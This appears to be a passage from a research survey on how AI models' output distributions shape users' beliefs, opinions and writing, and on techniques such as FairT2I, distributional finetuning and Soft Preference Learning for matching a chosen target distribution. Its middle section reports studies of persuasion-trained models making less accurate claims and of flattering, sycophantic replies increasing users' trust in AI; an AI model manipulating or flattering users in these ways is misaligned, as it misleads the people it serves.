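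The network exaggerated the bias because it was trained to be right as often as possible. The researchers also trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", and it then gave that answer every time. Because the faces held no useful information, always answering "more sad" was right more often than copying the 53/47 split, just as maximizing beats probability matching. Giving only the modal answer turned a 3-point bias into a 50-point one. A network trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias added didn't amplify the bias. Working with an accurate system improved people's judgments. Glickman and Sharot report that a widely used image generator can also make people's judgments more biased.

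A rough calculation shows how a loop might differ between targets. Suppose someone thinks that 20% of US chief executives are women, the average estimate in the gender survey. Each batch of pictures then moves that belief 7% of the way toward the share shown, about the size of the effect in the 2015 search experiment.

| What the pictures show | Share of women shown | Belief after 10 batches | Belief after 20 batches |
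|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| The user's own belief | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Population matching | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| Equal shares | 50% | 35% | 43% |

Showing equal shares corrects the underestimate fastest but eventually makes people overestimate, while matching the actual share corrects it more slowly without overshooting. A generator that shows users what they already expect leaves their mistake uncorrected, which is a reason not to use preferences as the target even if one cares only about accuracy. However, Kay and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after one viewing, so their experiment doesn't show whether the effects add up like this. People also learn about chief executives from other sources.

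Generated pictures could also affect the workforce itself. If they influence whom employers hire or which careers people consider, a generator that reproduces each group's current share of an occupation helps to preserve that share. Its outputs would then match the population partly because of their own influence.

### Assistants with opinions

Language models can affect users' opinions even when users ask only for help with writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text arguing one side. The side it argued influenced both their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterward.

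*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested deliberate persuasion on a larger scale, with 19 language models arguing about 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better prompts increased it by up to 27%. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Ordinary chatbot answers aren't meant to persuade, so their effect is probably smaller, but they reach many more people.

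The targets would affect public opinion differently. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and 55% of the public prefers A. Everyone asks a model, and one in ten people who get an answer they disagree with change their minds.

Under the modal target, everybody hears A, so only B's supporters hear the opposing view. Support for A rises to 59.5%, and after ten rounds it reaches 84%. With equal shares, A loses slightly more supporters than it gains because it starts with more, and its support falls to just under 52% after ten rounds.

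Population matching leaves support for A at 55%. In each round, 45% of A's supporters hear B and 55% of B's supporters hear A, so the same number of people switch in each direction. This is an advantage for anyone who thinks a company's model shouldn't move public opinion. However, support stays level only if both answers are equally persuasive, and population matching would also stop the model from spreading a good argument that most people haven't heard yet.

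Even with population matching, about 5% of the public in this example would change their minds in each round, and a random draw would determine who did. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) suggests that this concern is realistic. In the experiment, ChatGPT gave conflicting advice on whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Participants' judgments moved toward whichever advice they received, even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated its influence.

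If the model gave each user the answer they already favored, nobody in the example would switch, but the agreement could affect them in other ways. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in which flattering replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts, and more trusting of the AI. Steerable models carry this risk, particularly if they infer the user's perspective without being asked.

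### Writing that becomes more alike

An assistant can narrow what people write without favoring either side of an argument. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays without a model, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. Different people's essays were more alike when they used InstructGPT, but not when they used GPT-3. The text people wrote themselves was no less varied, so the similarity came mainly from what InstructGPT added.

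This fits the evidence that training after the text-prediction phase narrows a model's answers, and shows that the narrowing can carry over into documents with human authors. A model that matched the variety of human writing would presumably narrow those documents less.

In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative and better written, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories were also more similar to one another. Individual writers may have little reason to object, but as with algorithmic monoculture, a choice that helps each person can leave the group with less variety. User ratings of single stories would reward the model for its help without penalizing the loss of variety, which people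 can see only by comparing many stories.

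## How to make a model follow a chosen distribution

The modal target is the easiest for a model to meet. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to give the same answer every time, it did. When they asked for the first of five options in half of the runs and the fifth in the other half, it avoided the three in between but chose the first every time. Raising the temperature can't fix this, because on some tasks the model favored one answer so strongly that a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's maximum is 2.

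To produce equal shares or match a population, developers can have ordinary software outside the model make the random choice, or they can train the model to make it. Both approaches exist for pictures and text.

### Choosing attributes before drawing the picture

FairT2I, which Sakurai and Sato (2025) present in *Training-Free Bias Mitigation by LLM-Assisted Bias Detection and Latent Variable Guidance*, leaves the image generator unchanged.

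1. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reads the prompt and lists attributes that the picture will have to show, with possible values for each. For "a headshot of a psychologist" it listed gender, race and age, but also clothes, glasses, facial hair and background.
2. The developer sets a target for each attribute, such as equal shares or US labor statistics.
3. Software draws a value for each attribute at random from its target.
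4. GPT-4o mini works these values into the prompt, and the image generator draws the picture.

If y is the prompt, z an attribute and x the picture, a generator's pictures follow

p(x | y) = Σ p(z | y) · p(x | z, y), summed over the values of z

FairT2I replaces p(z | y), the generator's own distribution of attribute z for prompt y, with the target distribution. The paper's proof covers a related formula and assumes that the picture doesn't depend on the attribute once the prompt is fixed, in which case there would be nothing to correct. The replacement works without this assumption, as long as the generator follows the longer prompt that includes the attribute.

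Sakurai and Sato first aimed for equal gender and race shares across 50 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. The gap between actual and target shares, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences, fell from 0.206 to 0.012 for gender and from 0.391 to 0.186 for race. The race gap fell proportionally less, partly because Claude's lists left out Southeast Asian and Indian people.

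The gender figure of 0.012 probably comes from pooling all the occupations, because with 200 images per occupation even a perfect system would average about 0.04 by chance. In a pooled score, an excess of men among engineers offsets an excess of women among nurses, so the score can be low even when individual occupations are heavily skewed.

The workforce test is more informative because it scores each occupation separately. The table converts the published gender scores into percentage points.

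| Occupation | Error in share of women, before → after | Race distance, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 26 → 5 points | 0.61 → 0.07 |
| Computer programmer | 12 → 1 | 0.22 → 0.09 |
| Doctor | 27 → 4 | 0.21 → 0.11 |
| Nurse | 13 → 4 | 0.20 → 0.15 |
| Housekeeper | 10 → 1 | 1.02 → 0.20 |

FairT2I's gender errors were about as small as this test could detect, since chance alone would produce errors of 2 or 3 points. EntiGen uses fixed phrases, so it can't target a particular share. It nearly tripled the race distance for programmers, to 0.61, and more than doubled it for doctors and nurses. Fair Diffusion, which steers the image toward a randomly chosen attribute during generation, did better than FairT2I on race for doctors and nurses but worse on everything else.

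FairT2I didn't noticeably harm the pictures. On 50 general prompts with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, it raised a measure of variety from 11.7, the score at a typical guidance setting, to 19.2. The pictures scored slightly better for realism and slightly worse for matching the prompt. Turning guidance off gave a little more variety, 21.1, but made the pictures much less realistic. The main overhead of running FairT2I is two calls to language models.

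### Leaving settled attributes alone

For pictures of people, Sakurai and Sato report results only for occupations, which leave gender and race open, so they don't show whether FairT2I would leave a pope's gender alone. In the method that Friedrich and colleagues tested, Llama 3 checks which attributes are open by repeatedly completing a sentence like "The face of a pope is that of a ... person from ... descent", and a majority vote over its answers decides. Software then either steers the picture toward a randomly chosen open attribute or writes that attribute into the prompt. Rewriting the prompt gave better precision and recall.

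The researchers used sources such as Wikidata to establish which attributes were fixed. They could, for example, list every king of France with his recorded gender.

### Retraining the image generator

A developer can also finetune the generator to match the target distribution. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) do this in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* with a "distributional alignment loss", which penalizes the model when a batch of pictures doesn't match the target.

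1. The generator draws a batch of pictures for one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each face belongs to each category.
2. Software draws one label per picture from the target distribution. It then assigns the labels to the pictures so that the classifier's estimates would have to change as little as possible overall.
3. Averaging over many such draws gives the probability that each picture should have each label. The most probable label becomes the picture's goal, and its probability becomes the confidence in that goal.
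4. Training pushes each picture toward its goal but skips pictures with low confidence.

Suppose eight of ten CEOs look male and the target is equal shares. The two women keep their label, and on average three of the men receive the label "female", starting with those whose faces the classifier scores as least clearly male.

Two other penalties limit unwanted changes. One keeps each new picture close to what the original generator would have produced from the same random starting point, and the other keeps faces close to real photographs. The first penalty is weaker for faces that have to change. Shen and colleagues also had to modify the training algorithm, because corrections became too large and erratic as they passed back through the many steps of generating a picture. Without this change, the error hadn't fallen after 1,000 rounds.

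They report much smaller imbalances by gender, race and combinations of the two, including for prompts in styles that weren't used in training. The target doesn't have to be equal shares. In one test they aimed for 75% young and 25% old people while also balancing gender and race. Training five artificial words to put in front of the prompt was enough to reduce gender bias significantly.

A retrained generator needs more training for each new target, whereas FairT2I can change its target with every prompt. Friedrich and colleagues also warn that retrained generators tend to add variety where it doesn't belong.

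### Checking combinations

Multi-group proportional representation (MPR), which Jung and colleagues adapted from search engines, checks combinations such as Black women as well as single attributes. It compares generated pictures with a reference set:

MPR = largest value of |average of c over generated pictures − average of c over reference pictures|

Here c is a rule that gives each picture a number, and the maximum is over a family of rules. One such family is decision trees that check a few yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is a woman and whether the person is Black, and assign +1 or −1 to each combination of answers. A tree's depth is the number of attributes it checks. For trees of a given depth, MPR equals twice the largest total variation distance over all sets of that many attributes.

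If the reference has equal numbers of white women, white men, Black women and Black men, a generator that shows only white women and Black men, in equal numbers, scores 0 on a scale from 0 to 2 with one question, about either race or gender. It scores 1 with two questions, one about each.

Jung and colleagues also train generators to lower the score. At each step, software finds the rule with the largest gap and trains the generator to close it. Correcting only the latest gap could undo earlier progress. For example, fixing race could upset the balance of men and women. The software therefore stores earlier pictures and rules. The table shows average scores for several occupations, including chefs and nurses, measured against a balanced reference.

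| Method | Gender only | Gender, age and race |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 1.18 | 1.89 |
| EntiGen | 1.05 | 1.61 |
| Fair Diffusion, applied to gender | 0.27 | 1.32 |
| ITI-GEN, applied to all three | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Training on MPR | 0.08 | 0.25 |

Fair Diffusion removed most of the gender gap but left most of the combined gap. The scores are safest to compare with one another, because the original generator's gender score is 1.18, above the maximum of about 1 that the tree formula should give when the reference has equal numbers of men and women.

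The reference can also vary with the prompt. The six original programmers of ENIAC, an early computer, were all women. For a prompt about an ENIAC programmer, Stable Diffusion scored 0.40 against equal shares and 0.69 against a set of Google Images results that showed mostly women. Fair Diffusion reduced these scores to 0.03 and 0.32, so it nearly achieved equal shares of men and women, which is historically inaccurate for this prompt.

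Jung and colleagues note that 27 attributes combine to form more than 7 billion groups. Nobody can check them all, so someone has to decide how deep the trees should go.

### Separate controls for variety and the starting model

For text, Slocum and colleagues change the objective that makes preference training favor majority answers. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the reward for variety and the pull toward the starting model separate settings, α and β, and maximizes

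average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The entropy H(π) is high when the trained model's answers vary. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is high when its answers would have been unlikely from the starting model. With two possible answers, if a share p of raters prefers y, the best model gives it with probability

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary preference training. At α = 1, the raters' shares are no longer raised to a power. The table assumes β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often.

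| α | Model's share when 55% of raters prefer the answer | When 80% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 88% | 99.9999% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 94% |
| 1 | 55% | 80% |

The starting model still has some influence at α = 1. If it gave the 55% answer only 10% of the time, the trained model would give it 49.5% of the time.

In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α between its value in ordinary training and 1. Quality fell as α rose further, which they suspect is partly due to noise in the raters' choices. Reaching proportional shares is therefore possible in theory, but it lowers quality.

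Below that point, the method works well. Slocum and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral on ratings of chatbot replies. Across all nine pairings of three quality measures with three variety measures, their method offered a better trade-off than DPO at a higher temperature. Its answers also stayed mostly readable at settings where raising the temperature produced nonsense. On hard school math problems, it needed 84 attempts to match what DPO achieved with 128, though DPO did better on easier ones. These tests did not measure how closely answers match a population's opinions.

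### Prescribing the mix of views

In Soft Preference Learning, the raters determine how often each view appears. In stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues proposed in October 2026, the developer sets these frequencies separately as a target q. Training then maximizes the usual reward while keeping the mix of views close to q.

Dierking and colleagues prove that the best model changes only how often each view appears. Among answers that express the same view, the proportions stay as ordinary training would leave them. The share of view s is

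share(s) ∝ (share after ordinary training)^(1−a) × q(s)^a

where *a* runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the developer enforces the target more strictly. Suppose ordinary training would give one of two views 99% of the time and the target is 55%. The model gives it 92% of the time at a = 0.5, 65% at a = 0.9 and 55% at a = 1. If the strength of the penalty for missing the target stays fixed, no amount of pressure from the reward can eliminate a view that has a positive target, though the view may become rare.

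The practical version needs two AI judges. One identifies which prompts raise the issue, and the other rates each reply on a scale between two opposing views. Estimating the distribution of views for every prompt would take too many replies, so the software pools the ratings from all relevant prompts and compares their distribution with the target.

This shortcut weakens the guarantee. A model that always gave individualist advice about work and collectivist advice about family could match a 50/50 target without ever varying its answer to any one question. Dierking and colleagues consider the pooled target more natural, since users mostly care how views are spread across a topic. But the pooled target wouldn't reproduce the 55/20/15/10 split on the inequality question.

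The evidence is preliminary. In two tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training made the model express a rewarded view on one issue more often, while also bringing its mix of views on a different issue closer to the target.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Verbalized sampling, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, needs no training. The prompt asks for several answers at once. In the version that *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reproduces, the model also estimates how probable each answer is "relative to the full distribution". Software can then pick one answer at random, weighted by those probabilities, as the sample code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does.

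The method relies on models being better at describing a distribution than at sampling from it. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o five target distributions and tried eight prompts that asked for one answer at a time, including one with a step-by-step algorithm for drawing at random. The average total variation distance from the targets was at least 0.43 for every prompt. Asking for the whole distribution in one reply reduced it to 0.03.

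In that test, the prompt stated the target. On 100 OpinionQA questions, the model had to estimate public opinion itself, and the distance was 0.22 for described distributions and 0.46 for answers from simulated people. Verbalized sampling did about as well as plain description. For researchers who need a separate answer from each simulated person, Jang and colleagues suggest varying the wording and the order of the options, which reduced the error by 21%. Some of that gain may come from shuffling the options, which tends to push answers toward equal shares.

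Asking a model for probabilities doesn't always add variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling, which asks for a probability with each answer, with simply asking for all the answers to simple questions that have many correct ones. After 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 87% of the possible answers with verbalized sampling and 93% without it, while a small Llama model covered 94% and 92%.

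Quality can suffer too. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested a version that asks for unlikely answers. For GPT-5-nano, an AI judge's average score fell from 90.6 with ordinary requests to 83.2 with this version. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 89.7 to 85.2. A developer who wants to match a population wouldn't favor unlikely answers, so their loss might be smaller.

### Training on distributions of answers

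Models can also learn from tasks that have many valid answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains on a broad collection of such tasks and tests on data from sources left out of training. The tuned models predicted multiple-choice answers better than base models, which are trained only to predict text, in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. However, they picked the right answer about as often, improving in 3 cases and declining in 2. They were better calibrated than both the base models and the instruction-tuned versions in 9 of 15 cases. The method therefore mostly restores what instruction tuning had removed.

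Training on opinion surveys is a more direct way to match a population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* reports that training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on OpinionQA reduced its Wasserstein distance from public opinion from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it hadn't seen. The best single temperature for all questions gave a distance of 0.17. Training on one topic, such as politics, also improved the match on nearly every other topic.

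Training worked less well for open-ended questions. With questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, it reduced the total variation distance on new questions only from 0.74 to 0.67. Survey training also made the model less accurate on a test of general knowledge, and after the game-show training the model often told jokes without a punchline.

A developer who already has survey results for a question can draw answers from them without a model. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, therefore ask whether a trained model can match the full survey more closely than its training data does. When they fitted Qwen3 32B to small survey samples, its answers and the samples had the same Jensen–Shannon divergence from the full survey, 0.012. They then added a stage that uses many pairs of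 groups to teach the model how answers shift when one trait changes, such as from rural to urban, and the divergence fell to 0.008. They estimate that the method needs 53% to 69% less survey data for the same accuracy.

The extra stage assumes that each trait has the same effect regardless of a person's other traits, so it would miss, for example, an age gap that exists among Democrats but not among Republicans.

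On new questions, the divergence was 0.342 with prompting alone, 0.200 after ordinary training on survey distributions and 0.183 with the extra stage. On new populations, it was 0.317, 0.179 and 0.169. Most of the gain came from the ordinary training. However, the prompts asked for a single option, and models usually match opinion better when they state percentages, so prompting may come closer to training than these figures indicate.

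A low divergence can also hide a failure to distinguish between groups. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B to answer as individual survey respondents. Their method compares the model's recent answers for a group with the group's real ones:

reward for an answer = its share among people in the group − its recent share in the model's answers

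If 55% of a group chose A and the model has been giving A 80% of the time, another A gets a reward of −0.25. For answers on an ordered scale, the reward also accounts for the order. The model gets a further point for matching the individual respondent's answer. The table gives results for 65 questions that weren't in the training data.

| Method | Individual answers correct | Divergence from groups' answers | Match with differences between groups |
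|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution for everyone, from the real survey | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Model without extra training | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.23 |
| Trained to match distributions | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.06 |
| Rewarded for matching individuals | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.31 |
| Rewarded for individuals and groups | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.33 |

The last column is a correlation, where 1 means that the model's groups differ from the overall average in the same pattern as real groups. Giving everyone the same distribution produces the lowest divergence but almost no match with group differences. The combined reward reproduces those differences best, but its divergence is nearly three times that of the model trained to match distributions. Ma and colleagues matched groups on one trait at a time, so their method doesn't guarantee realistic answers for groups defined by several traits, such as older Black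 Republicans.

### Classification errors and separate conversations

Training toward a target usually requires a classifier to label each output, for example by the apparent race of a face or the view expressed in a reply. Labeling errors matter most for small groups. Suppose a group should appear in 1% of pictures, but the classifier wrongly assigns 2% of everyone else to it. Even if the generator never shows the group, the measured share is 2%, so training would push the group's share down when it should go up. Equal shares are easier to enforce, because a 2% error rate hardly matters when the target is 50%.

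Separate conversations are harder to deal with, because a model can't notice that the last ten CEOs it gave to other users were men.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a partial solution. Its training method gives a model numbered roles, such as "You are role 3", and rewards each role for giving an answer unlike those of the other roles, as long as the answer is above a minimum quality. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different ones, compared with about 18 before training. The model's average score on general tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. But software has to give each conversation a role number, and the method rewards different answers rather than answers that match a chosen distribution.

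If conversations share no records, a model can follow a target distribution across them only by making an independent random draw in each one, and the results will match the target only on average. If each draw has a 33% chance of producing a woman, a set of 30 CEOs will usually include between 5 and 15 women. A company could reduce this variation by keeping a central tally, but its software would have to count "a CEO" and "the head of a large company" as requests for the same kind of person.
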